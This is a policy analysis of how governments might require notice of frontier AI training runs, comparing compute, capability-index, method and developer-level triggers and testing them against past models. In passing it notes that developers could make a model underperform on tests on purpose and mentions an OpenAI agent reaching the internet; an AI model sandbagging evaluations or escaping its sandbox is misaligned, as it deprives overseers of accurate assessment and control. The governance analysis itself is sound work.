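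Hobbhahn and colleagues try to limit the expense of testing. In their illustrative version, a model that scores below 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. They suggest that a benchmark may be too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days to set up and run. They also propose that the regulator revise the benchmarks and thresholds every six months.

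The regulator would still have to decide how many models belong among "the most advanced". Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, set a record score of 162.5 on Epoch AI's index, and no model in Epoch AI's data passed it before mid-August. Two models had scores whose 90 per cent confidence intervals included 162.5, and nine scored within seven points of it. A rule that required notice of models that matched the record might therefore have covered none, two or nine, depending on how it defined "match". Hobbhahn and colleagues would set the threshold between the weakest model in the leading group and the strongest one outside it, but would let the authority choose the reference model.

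Like a fixed computing threshold, a fixed reference model soon becomes outdated. GPT-4o scored about 129 on Epoch AI's index when OpenAI released it in May 2024. By August 2025, gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's small open models, scored 137. Regular updates keep the comparison current, but it still covers developers who are catching up as well as those in the lead.

### Beating the trend by a margin

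A trend-based rule requires notice only when models improve faster than expected. Epoch AI's index suits such a rule because it has no maximum score. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark from the results of many models, and gives more weight to success on hard ones. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A regulator can convert a margin in months into points:

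margin = 14 × months ÷ 12

Six months of progress is therefore 7 points, and three months is 3.5. Epoch AI reported in its newsletter of 11 November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169. That 5-point rise equals about 4.3 months of progress, so a rule with a three-month margin would require notice of Fable 5.2 but one with a six-month margin would not.

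That calculation compares Fable 5.2 with the previous record, but the rule could use a different baseline. At 14 points a year, the record should have risen by about 2.6 points in the 67 days between Astra's release on 3 September and Fable 5.2's on 9 November. Epoch AI also fitted a straight line through earlier records, and Astra was already above it.

| Baseline | Expected score on 9 November | Fable 5.2's lead | Notice with a 3.5-point margin | Notice with a 7-point margin |
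|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous record | 169.0 | 5.0 | Yes | No |
| Previous record plus normal progress since 3 September | 171.6 | 2.4 | No | No |
| Epoch AI's trend line | 167.9 | 6.1 | Yes | No |

The previous record is the simplest baseline, but with it a long series of small improvements can add up to a large gain without triggering a notice. Between OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and Fable 5 in June 2026, the record rose by almost 20 points in 11 steps. The largest step was 3.2 points, so even a 3.5-point margin would have produced no notice in those 18 months.

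One remedy could be to adapt Anthropic's old comparison with the last fully tested model, and measure each rise from the last model that required notice. Starting with o1, a 7-point margin would have required notice for GPT-5, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-6 Astra. Three notices in 21 months are few enough for a recipient to read each one closely.

Measurement error is a bigger problem. The 90 per cent confidence interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, about 3.2 points either side of the central estimate. If the scores of Astra and Fable 5.2 are as uncertain as Fable 5's and their errors are independent, the interval for the 5-point difference between them runs from about 0.5 to 9.5, which includes both margins. Some of the errors probably cancel out because the models take many of the same tests, but a margin of 3.5 points is still small relative to the measurement error.

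Scores can also change after release. Epoch AI's September data gave Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 150.0, but its later page, *Claude Opus 4.5*, gives 152. The same page lists the best score of any model as 173, a point lower than the November newsletter reported. Epoch AI calls the scale arbitrary and says it may revisit the two scores that anchor it, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. A legal rule would need to specify which edition of the index applies on a given date.

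The trend can change. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that progress sped up from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. At 8 points a year, a six-month margin is only 4 points, and Fable 5.2 would have exceeded it. If AI development accelerates again and the regulator updates the trend, the margin in points will grow too, and the faster pace will count as normal. A regulator worried about acceleration should keep the old trend as the baseline for several years and accept the extra notices.

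### Worn-out tests and hidden skills

A test can't show a jump in capability once models get nearly everything right. Hobbhahn and colleagues would retire a benchmark when the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum. They thought it plausible that HumanEval, one of the four benchmarks in their example, had stopped separating the leading models by May 2025. Harder tests can also stop being useful quickly. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 5 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, according to Epoch AI's page for the model. The best model on the same page scores 100 per cent.

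An index can outlast any one of its tests, because its operator can add harder ones. But averaging can hide a large gain in the capability that matters most. Suppose an index gives equal weight to ten tests, and a new model improves from 20 to 80 per cent on the hacking test while its other results stay the same. Its average rises by 6 points, the same as if it had improved by 6 points on every test. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can score low on its index even if it is very capable in its own field.

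Ordinary benchmarks may not measure the relevant dangers at all. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks with the abilities and tendencies that the EU associates with systemic risk, and found a poor match. Developers had not designed those benchmarks to measure such risk. A large rise in a general score is therefore a reason to examine a model more closely, but the recipient of a notification can't tell from it what to prepare for.

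Safeguards can also distort test results. When evaluators tested Fable 5, its safety filters sometimes blocked a question, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer in Fable 5's place. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8 per cent of the tasks in one index. Outsiders could not test Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly. A notification rule based on what a model can do would need results from a version without such filters, and usually only the developer has that version. Developers could also make a model underperform on purpose.

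A regulator can reduce several of these problems by using more than one test. It could require notice if a model either beat the trend on a general index or made a large gain on a separate test of hacking, biology or another named danger. The separate tests would catch specialised improvements that an average hides, and the index might catch a broad advance that the separate tests don't cover.

Each extra test also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of ten tests has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly showing a jump, and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. The regulator could let the developer repeat a test that gave a surprising result before the notice is due. This would take a few days, which is acceptable if the tests take place early enough.

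### Testing before the run ends

The most serious objection to a capability trigger is that notice would come too late to be of much use, because a developer can't test a model until it has been trained.

Testing checkpoints, the versions of a model that developers save during training, would recover some of that time. A developer could run a few tests that take little compute at fixed points and send a notice as soon as one result passed the margin. The developer would compare each checkpoint with the same earlier model, so that a gradual rise in capability over the run would still count.

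However, test results from early checkpoints are hard to interpret. A model fresh from pre-training may do badly on a test even though it has most of the underlying knowledge, so the developer may have to briefly post-train a copy to get a meaningful result. Results on agent tests also depend on the tools the model can use. Hobbhahn and colleagues would specify a minimum set, including a way to run commands and edit code. Checkpoints from a later reinforcement learning run are easier to test because the model already follows instructions, but the release may be near by then.

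To get notice before training begins, the regulator would have to base the trigger on a forecast. Suppose the record is 169 and a model must beat it by 3.5 points, scoring 172.5, to count as a jump. A developer expects its next model to score 171, with a 90 per cent chance of scoring between 167 and 175. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the model has about a 27 per cent chance of reaching 172.5. A rule that required notice only when a jump was more likely than not would miss this run. Lowering the cut-off to a 10 per cent chance would cover it, but about three in four runs with that forecast would end without a jump.

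The low cut-off makes sense because a missed jump may do far more harm than an unnecessary notice. It also keeps the rule usable when forecasts are imprecise, as they often are. Epoch AI's trend gave a 90 per cent range of 164.5 to 174.1 for a new record-holder on 12 November, which is wider than either margin. A developer should be able to forecast more precisely, since it knows the planned computation, data and methods, and can train small trial models first. But Hobbhahn and colleagues describe predicting particular abilities from scaling laws as "still elusive", so forecasts of a general score will probably be more reliable than forecasts of hacking skill.

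The developer could report its expected score and range before the run, then update them when a checkpoint scores outside that range. Such a result would be enough to require a notice, even if the developer had expected an ordinary model.

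## Reporting by developer instead of by run, and the case against notices

Definitions based on size, method, automation or capability all require someone to decide whether a particular run is new. Some researchers would avoid that decision by having each large developer report regularly on all its work. Other critics doubt that developers should have to send notices at all, because notices might do little good or cause harm.

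### Why the developer might be a better unit than the run

An AI product's abilities often come from more than one training run. The product may combine several models with software, called scaffolding, that lets them use tools and divide up work, and it may do better when it uses more computation on each answer. For these reasons, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes attaching legal duties to companies that spend heavily on AI instead of to individual models. Its example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, yet could beat many frontier models at maths and programming. Hundreds of such models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, although none of their training runs would stand out.

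Danger can also arise when a developer connects two models. Suppose one is a highly capable agent without secret information about biological weapons, and the other is a weak model that has it. A notice about either model's training run would not reveal the risk of using them together. Other risks involve no training run. A company might guard a powerful algorithm so poorly that a foreign government could steal it, or quietly abolish the committee responsible for preventing such a theft.

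Training runs were convenient to regulate when progress came mainly from larger pre-training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could then follow progress by tracking scarce chips and energy. They learn less from this information when progress comes from other sources.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking than like drugs, because a widely used model needs constant monitoring for new attacks. Regulators assess each drug because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise banks because a safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail.

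Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, a developer would regularly disclose any major new capability or dangerous tendency it had found in the models it was training, storing or using, and how it had looked for them. Between these reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm, such as releasing a model, connecting it to a new system or trying a new form of training. The developer would not have to decide whether a model it trained further in July was the same one it had trained in January, because "nothing of legal significance turns on drawing the boundaries between different models".

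Part of the problem remains, because the developer still has to forecast whether a planned run will improve its models enough to count as "substantial." But a wrong forecast does less damage under this arrangement, because if the developer fails to report a major decision between regular reports, the gain should still appear in the next one. When only a new run triggers a notice, the recipient may never hear of the run if the developer fails to send the notice.

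### Spending and revenue tests

A rule for developers needs its own threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They stress that the figure is only an illustration. Because planned spending counts, the rule can apply to a company before it has trained anything.

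In a May 2026 letter to President Trump, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) adopted their argument with different numbers. The letter recommends covering developers that spent at least $100 million on computation for frontier training in the past 12 months, or frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual AI revenue. It would count affiliated companies together so that a developer could not avoid coverage by dividing its spending among them. However, the letter was about government review of models before release and did not propose notice of training runs.

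By August, Americans for Responsible Innovation had partly returned to a run-based test. The blueprint in its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* covers a developer only if it has trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Covered developers would file confidential reports every quarter, plus an extra one within four business days of discovering a material change. This system is modeled on the reports that American listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

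These filings would cover only the automation of AI research and give figures an auditor can check, such as the share of computation devoted to autonomous work and the share of AI output that people examine. A record-breaking run that engineers carried out in the usual way would not require an extra filing, but each developer's safety framework would have to state when the developer notifies the federal authorities.

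Anthropic (2026) also combines the two kinds of test in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The revenue threshold is about five times the $100 million or so that Anthropic suggested in 2025 in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*.

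Under the framework, developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, covering every model they offer to outsiders and any substantially riskier model they use internally. When they release a materially more capable model, they would also publish a document on it. They would report critical safety incidents to a government agency within 15 days of discovering them. Starting a run would not trigger any of these duties.

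Four invented companies show how much the wording matters:

| | Established developer | New laboratory without a product | Company that combines many small models | Small, efficient developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual research and development | $5 billion | $600 million | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Of which, computation for frontier training | $2 billion | $150 million | $200 million | $10 million |
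| Annual AI revenue | $3 billion | None | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Largest run, in FLOP | 5 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| May letter | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| August blueprint | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic's framework | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

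The argument for regulating developers was meant to cover companies like the one that combines many small models, but both tests that also require a large run exclude that company.

A dollar threshold also exempts larger and larger runs as computation gets cheaper, unless the regulator lowers it. Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP implies that $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If a dollar buys twice as much computation every two years, $100 million buys about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026. The threshold does, however, keep down the number of companies that must report.

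### Developers that escape the test

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable". They point to DeepSeek as evidence that a small organisation can produce an influential and potentially risky model. They also warn that a test of overall company size could cover a large firm in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. Counting only AI spending would exclude that firm, but could still miss the small organisation.

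Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They say they don't have a very good answer to this, but recommend investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. They still think the leading developers would need separate supervision, because new dangers may appear at those companies first.

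A regulator could narrow the gap by covering any developer that either spent $1 billion or trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, instead of requiring both. This rule would cover all the invented companies except the small, efficient one, but it would mean more paperwork for companies with a single large run.

Developers that work in secret are harder to cover. A laboratory without a product has no revenue to count, and one without outside investors may tell nobody what it spends. If a developer splits into several companies, courts and regulators can sometimes treat them as one, as banking regulators do with firms under common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such tricks to be obvious because only five to ten American firms are at the frontier. That is reasonable for well-known companies, but it doesn't help with a developer the regulator has never heard of, or one in a country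 that won't cooperate.

### Important facts in long reports

Regular reporting can also hide a fact among others. Bommasani and colleagues found this problem in systems for reporting harmful incidents in other fields, where overly broad criteria "risk drowning signal in noise". They recommend starting with a narrow set of reportable events and widening it after reviewing the reports received.

The timing of reports makes the problem worse. Suppose a developer publishes its risk reports on 1 January and 1 July, and starts an unusually large run on 5 January. Under Anthropic's framework, the developer might first mention the resulting model in the July report, nearly six months after training began. By then the model could already have helped to build its successor.

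Drafters can reduce both problems by separating changes from background. Anthropic would have each report discuss material changes in capability since the last one, and the August blueprint puts urgent changes in a separate filing. A short notice at the start of each large run could accompany either kind of report. But somebody in the company has to recognise that a fact is important before it can go in the right place. When one of OpenAI's agents reached the internet in May 2026, a team noticed, yet the leaders who handled a related problem in July did not know what it meant. A better form might not have helped them.

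### Doubts that notices do any good

Critics of AI regulation usually object to government approval or review, and say little about a notice that training has begun. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, is a prominent example. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that after Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, Sacks asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down. Sacks would rely on product liability, under which companies pay for harm their products cause, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes Sacks as saying of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic."

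Liability gives developers a reason to be careful without requiring officials to understand a training run. But courts award damages after the harm, and a cyber agency needs time to prepare before it. A country can have both liability and notification rules. Europe's strict product liability rules take effect on 9 December 2026, alongside the existing duty to notify the Commission. Anthropic and Americans for Responsible Innovation both say that complying with their proposed rules should not protect a developer from lawsuits.

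Koonin (2026), a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objects more fundamentally that rules on development at the global frontier face a verification problem that earlier dual-use technologies did not pose, though he considers it feasible to regulate how people use AI within a country. His argument suggests that only honest developers would file notices. Penalties for false statements and protection for whistleblowers, which both proposals include, might help inside one country. Even without them, an honest notice would let evaluators plan their work, but it would be much less useful to a government that wanted to know whether a foreign rival had stopped training.

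### Alerting rivals

A developer that learns of a competitor's large run might start its own sooner or cut short its safety tests to release first. This is plausible, but there seems to be no documented case of a training notice having that effect. A related concern is that government involvement slows American companies. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that limits on releasing and exporting American models could help Chinese rivals. That objection is to delay, however, and a notice doesn't delay a run that can start the same day.

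To keep the notice from competitors, the developer could give it to a government body that must keep it confidential, and the government could publish the dates after the model's release. If a run took 120 days and release followed 60 days later, rivals would learn nothing from the notice for six months. The public would also go without warning for those six months, so confidential notice helps only if officials use the time well.

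Publishing combined figures, as the August blueprint proposes for AI research, would inform the public sooner. But when the group is small, developers can infer a lot about each other from the total. Suppose a regulator announces that three developers used 9 × 10^26 FLOP between them in a quarter. A developer that used 4 × 10^26 would know that its two competitors used 5 × 10^26 together. If there were only two developers, each could work out the other's figure exactly. With so few companies at the frontier, the regulator may need to round or delay even an annual total.

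### A store of secrets worth stealing

A file containing every leading developer's training plans would interest foreign intelligence services. Tillipman (2026), in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, acknowledges a similar danger in giving one institution early access to every covered model. She would split the work by having the government publish a common testing method and letting accredited outside assessors do secure tests in different places. Classified details would stay in controlled annexes.

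The simpler protection for training notices is to collect less information. A notice might contain only the expected dates, a contact and a range for the compute, such as 1 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer would keep the technical records, and inspectors could examine them at the developer. The August blueprint works partly this way, since developers keep internal records that the regulator can examine when it has questions about a filing.

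A short factual notice may also be easier to defend in an American court. Requiring a company to publish something can raise free-speech objections. Bommasani and colleagues report that courts are more likely to uphold a requirement if the information is purely factual and not unduly burdensome to provide. A start date fits that description better than an opinion about how dangerous the model will be.

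But a recipient with only dates and a range cannot tell whether the developer has changed its architecture or handed its research to AI, and has few details to check against each other. A notice detailed enough to support those definitions is also more valuable to a thief. Bommasani and colleagues think developers can disclose sensitive commercial information to government at little risk, provided the government can assure them that its security is good, but none of these proposals shows that it is. An exemption from public-records law prevents rivals from getting the notices through records requests but does not protect against hacking.

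### Favouring large companies

Critics also suspect that established developers want rules because they can afford to follow them. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. But some people who make this complaint about AI want more government involvement. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) rejects President Trump's view that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the regulation.

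Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but calls the plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". One complaint is that Amodei would require other companies to adopt testing practices that Anthropic already has. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent, since they could earn far more by joining the company they were checking. Karpf argues that bank supervisors can do a similar job because the government requires their presence and can impose heavy fines.

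*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, notes that high thresholds exempt smaller developers, which addresses the narrower worry about paperwork. A growing company might still sell itself to a larger one to avoid a threshold that triggers expensive audits, but it is unlikely to do so to avoid a two-page form.

Stopping large companies from shaping the rules themselves is harder. Self-regulatory organisations are industry bodies that write and enforce binding rules under a government agency's supervision. An article in Lawfare argues that careful design can limit capture of these bodies. Members could appeal the body's decisions to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. The executive branch is considering such a body for AI, but that body has not yet had to resist pressure from the companies it would regulate.

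### From notice to licence

The most serious objection is that officials could turn a notice into a request for permission. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that registration can become licensing, as in China, where the government can veto AI products. It fears that an American administration with the power to vet models could demand concessions from developers, including limits on speech.

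Events in 2026 made this fear more credible. The June executive order disclaimed mandatory licensing. But later that month, after officials had restricted models already released, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the voluntary programme had become a preapproval regime in which "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed". OpenAI agreed to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 but, RANE reports, said this kind of government access should not be "the long-term default".

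A notification law could protect developers by letting them begin as soon as they have sent the notice, and by stating that officials' failure to reply does not count as refusal. The August blueprint would never penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone, and its emergency orders to halt development would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court. Anthropic lists, as one option, a rule that would let the agency act only on specified violations, and only by suing. The law could also send notices to a separate agency, so that the officials who read them had no power over releases.

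Tillipman describes how government purchasing could get around all of these protections. The major developers sell to the federal government or want to, so an agency awarding contracts can favour companies that take part in a voluntary process. Once most suppliers take part, the agency can make participation a condition of bidding. FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, began as guidance to agencies, became a practical requirement for selling to them, and later entered federal law. A training-notice law could forbid its own regulator from refusing a run, but that wouldn't stop a purchasing officer at another agency from asking whether the regulator had been satisfied, and no proposal has yet been shown to prevent this.

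## Which past runs each definition would have caught, and how early

This section applies the definitions to six models: OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023), o1 (2024), GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 (both 2025), DeepSeek's R1 (2025) and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (2026). Because all six are famous, they can show which important runs a definition would have missed, but not how many ordinary runs it would have covered. Longer lists of models give some idea of that number.

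### How much computation the runs used

DeepSeek published far more about R1 than the other developers did about their models, so the estimate of R1's training compute is the firmest. Epoch AI began with V3, the model R1 was built from. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training. The first phase of reinforcement learning had about 8,000 steps. If each step used 1,024 questions, with 64 attempts at each question and 4,000 tokens per attempt, the model generated about 2.1 trillion tokens, and this phase took roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The number of questions is a guess from DeepSeek's earlier work, and half as many would halve the estimate for this phase. A second phase may have used as much compute again. The total is a little over 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU's threshold.

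Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute fall on both sides of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI inferred 6.4 × 10^25 from the model's test scores, using a method that is typically off by a factor of about two. Epoch AI separately estimated that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 30 per cent of the chips' rated speed, that comes to between 9 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^26 FLOP. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* puts the model's pre-training at ten times GPT-4's, or about 2 × 10^26.

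OpenAI's training run probably lasted from May to September 2024, when the American executive order still covered runs above 10^26 operations. If the higher estimates are right, the order covered this run, and OpenAI finished it months before xAI released Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI recorded above that threshold.

Epoch AI can't infer how much computation o1's training took from its scores, because part of a reasoning model's performance comes from the computing it does while answering. It assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, which took between 1 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and that the extra training added 1 to 30 per cent. That would put o1's total between 1 × 10^25 and 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

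GPT-5 broke a pattern in which each generation used about 100 times the computation of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that continuing the pattern would have taken 10^27 FLOP for pre-training alone. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, but gives no figure.

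Anthropic has not published how much computing power it used to train Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculated from Anthropic's overall supply of computing power that the run took around 10^27 FLOP.

The next table adds Epoch Capabilities Index scores, using Epoch AI data through December 2025. The last column compares each model's score with the best score of any earlier model.

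| Model | Computation in FLOP | Quality of the estimate | Index score and range | Change from the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low precision, from chips and duration | 125.8 (114.6 to 132.7) | +7.2 |
| o1 | 1 to 6.5 × 10^25 | Speculative | 142.3 (139.9 to 143.8) | +5.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 4 × 10^24 | Good for pre-training, rougher for the rest | 139.3 (135.2 to 141.2) | −3.0 |
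| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25, or 0.9 to 4 × 10^26 | Two methods that disagree | 137.2 (131.4 to 139.3) | −5.1 |
| GPT-5 | Less than GPT-4.5 | No figure | 150 (fixed by Epoch AI to anchor the scale) | +1.3 |
| Mythos Preview | About 10^27 | One person's speculation | None in these data | Not known |

### New methods and AI's part in the work

The clearest change of method came with o1, the first of the six to rely on large-scale reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. R1 came out within weeks of the full version of o1. It had the same architecture as V3 but was trained differently.

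R1's reinforcement learning used group relative policy optimisation. The model attempts a question many times, and the training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. If half of the attempts are right and earn 1, and the other half earn 0, the right ones get +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training then makes the right ones more likely. This takes less computation than the usual approach, which needs a separate algorithm to estimate how good each attempt is. DeepSeek had introduced the procedure in earlier work, so even R1's most distinctive technique was new only at this scale. But in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, one researcher said that almost all later reinforcement learning on language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1.

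OpenAI changed its training infrastructure for GPT-4.5. The technical notes *GPT 4.5* quote Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, explaining that no single cluster of chips was large enough, so the company had to train across several. GPT-5 relied on more post-training of a smaller model. OpenAI never published GPT-4's architecture, and Anthropic is withholding the details of what made Mythos Preview better.

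There is even less public evidence on AI's share of the work. The main source is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and concluded that AI had not significantly helped them. It considers this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate in public. Outside reviewers received more detail.

In a survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that the finished Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that doubling the pace of progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger, or about fortyfold, whereas Cotra later estimated about tenfold. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, Anthropic's figure implies that a fourfold gain speeds up progress about 1.3 times. Cotra's simplest model gives 1.6, which is also short of a doubling. The survey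 also concerns the help Mythos Preview could give with later models, whereas its own training run depended on help from weaker predecessors.

About 600,000 of the roughly 800,000 examples in R1's last round of fine-tuning came from an earlier version of the model. Scientific American also mentions media reports that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. AI supplied much of the material in this run, even if people made every research decision, so a rule based on AI's share of the work would have to specify whether writing the training data counts.

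### Which runs would have required notice

The table below applies seven possible rules. The relative size rule covers any run above a tenth of the largest so far. The method rule compares a model with its developer's earlier ones, and the automation rule depends on whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. Both capability rules use the three-month margin of 3.5 points.

| Rule | GPT-4 | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Mythos Preview |
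|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP | Probably | Probably | No | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| More than 10^26 FLOP | No | Probably not | No | Unknown | Unknown | Probably |
| More than a tenth of the largest run | Yes | Probably | Narrowly no | Yes | Unknown | Probably |
| New architecture or objective | Unknown | Yes | Yes | None known | None known | Unknown |
| AI doubles the pace of progress | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No, in Anthropic's judgement |
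| Beats the record by 3.5 points | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Probably, on Anthropic's own index |
| Beats the developer's own best by 3.5 points | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Probably, on Anthropic's own index |

None of the size rules would have caught R1, although it performed about as well as o1 and anybody could download it. Metabrain, a far less prominent model from the oil company Aramco, is above 10^25 on Epoch AI's list. GPT-4.5 would have triggered two size rules and perhaps all three, yet it scored five points below o1, which had come out two months earlier. A government that received notices only about size in early 2025 would have heard about GPT-4.5 but not about R1, the stronger model.

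Epoch AI's explanation of GPT-5 shows why this can happen. New techniques made post-training so productive that a developer could cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train needs only $20 million of pre-training with the same post-training. If each operation costs the same, a run of 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, shrinks to about 1.1 × 10^25, just above the European one. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate that varies between benchmarks.

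It is less certain why OpenAI didn't apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, data and computation for the necessary experiments, and was under pressure from competitors. Epoch AI expected the fall in training computation to be temporary, because post-training was growing about tenfold every four months and would soon make up a large part of the total. In the same analysis, it says GPT-5 probably took more computation to develop than GPT-4.5 if experiments count, because OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A size rule that included experiments might therefore have ranked GPT-5 above GPT-4.5.

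GPT-5 also shows how much the capability rules depend on which earlier model is used for comparison. It scored only 1.3 points higher than o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. But Epoch AI reports that GPT-5's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time, was 25 times GPT-4's. GPT-4's had been 36 times GPT-3's. A rule that measured the rise from the last notified model would have covered GPT-5 (see the index example in the section on capability). Similarly, GPT-4.5 did not improve on o1, but it beat GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous general model without built-in reasoning, by more than seven points.

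Whether Mythos Preview would have been caught depends on Anthropic's own measurements. Anthropic built a version of the Epoch index from about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. It found that its models had begun to improve 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it placed the break in the trend. It later put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the line through its earlier models, which is more than the margin in the table but less than a six-month margin. Few existing tests were hard enough for the model, so its score is especially uncertain.

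People have also disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was a leap in hacking ability. It was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. But *How good is Mythos?* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 of the 32 steps in its best attempt. A rule that required notice when a model finished the whole attack would have covered Mythos Preview. A rule based on the increase in completed steps would have recorded a gain of four steps. Epoch AI notes another sceptical argument, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and GPT-5.5's launch caused no catastrophe.

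The two approaches also differ in how many other models they cover. Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, but in its index data only five models released from March 2023 to December 2025 beat the record by at least 3.5 points: GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, o1-mini, o1 and Gemini 3 Pro. In a later edition of the index, Gemini 3 Pro falls just short. So few models qualify mainly because of the margin. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leader from February 2024 onwards, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks, so a rule without a margin would have produced frequent notices.

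Some of the answers in the table could be wrong. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 was 7.2 points, but the two scores' uncertainty ranges overlap, and a June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored four points lower than the original. The relative size rule depends on runs that nobody outside a company knows about. By public estimates in 2024, the threshold of a tenth of the largest run was 5 × 10^24 FLOP. R1 fell slightly below it and o1 exceeded it. If GPT-4.5's secret run had already reached 4 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold was 4 × 10^25, and o1 might have been exempt too.

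### When a developer knows the size of a run

Notice is worth more the earlier it comes. Companies don't publish their planning schedules, but Erben and colleagues reason that nobody spends tens of millions of dollars on computation without a plan. They identify six points at which a developer learns more about how large a run will be:

| Point | Usual timing | What the developer knows | Problem with notice at this point |
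|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | Design concepts, approximate number of parameters, most computation available | Very uncertain |
| Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | Architecture, amount of data, preliminary plan | Still substantially uncertain |
| Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Tested architecture and settings | The method may still change |
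| Commitment of resources to pre-training | Up to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and reserved chips | Little time for the regulator to prepare |
| Start of training | First day | Actual use of the chips | The developer has already committed the money |
| End of training | Typically 2 to 6 months later | The exact total | Too late for prevention |

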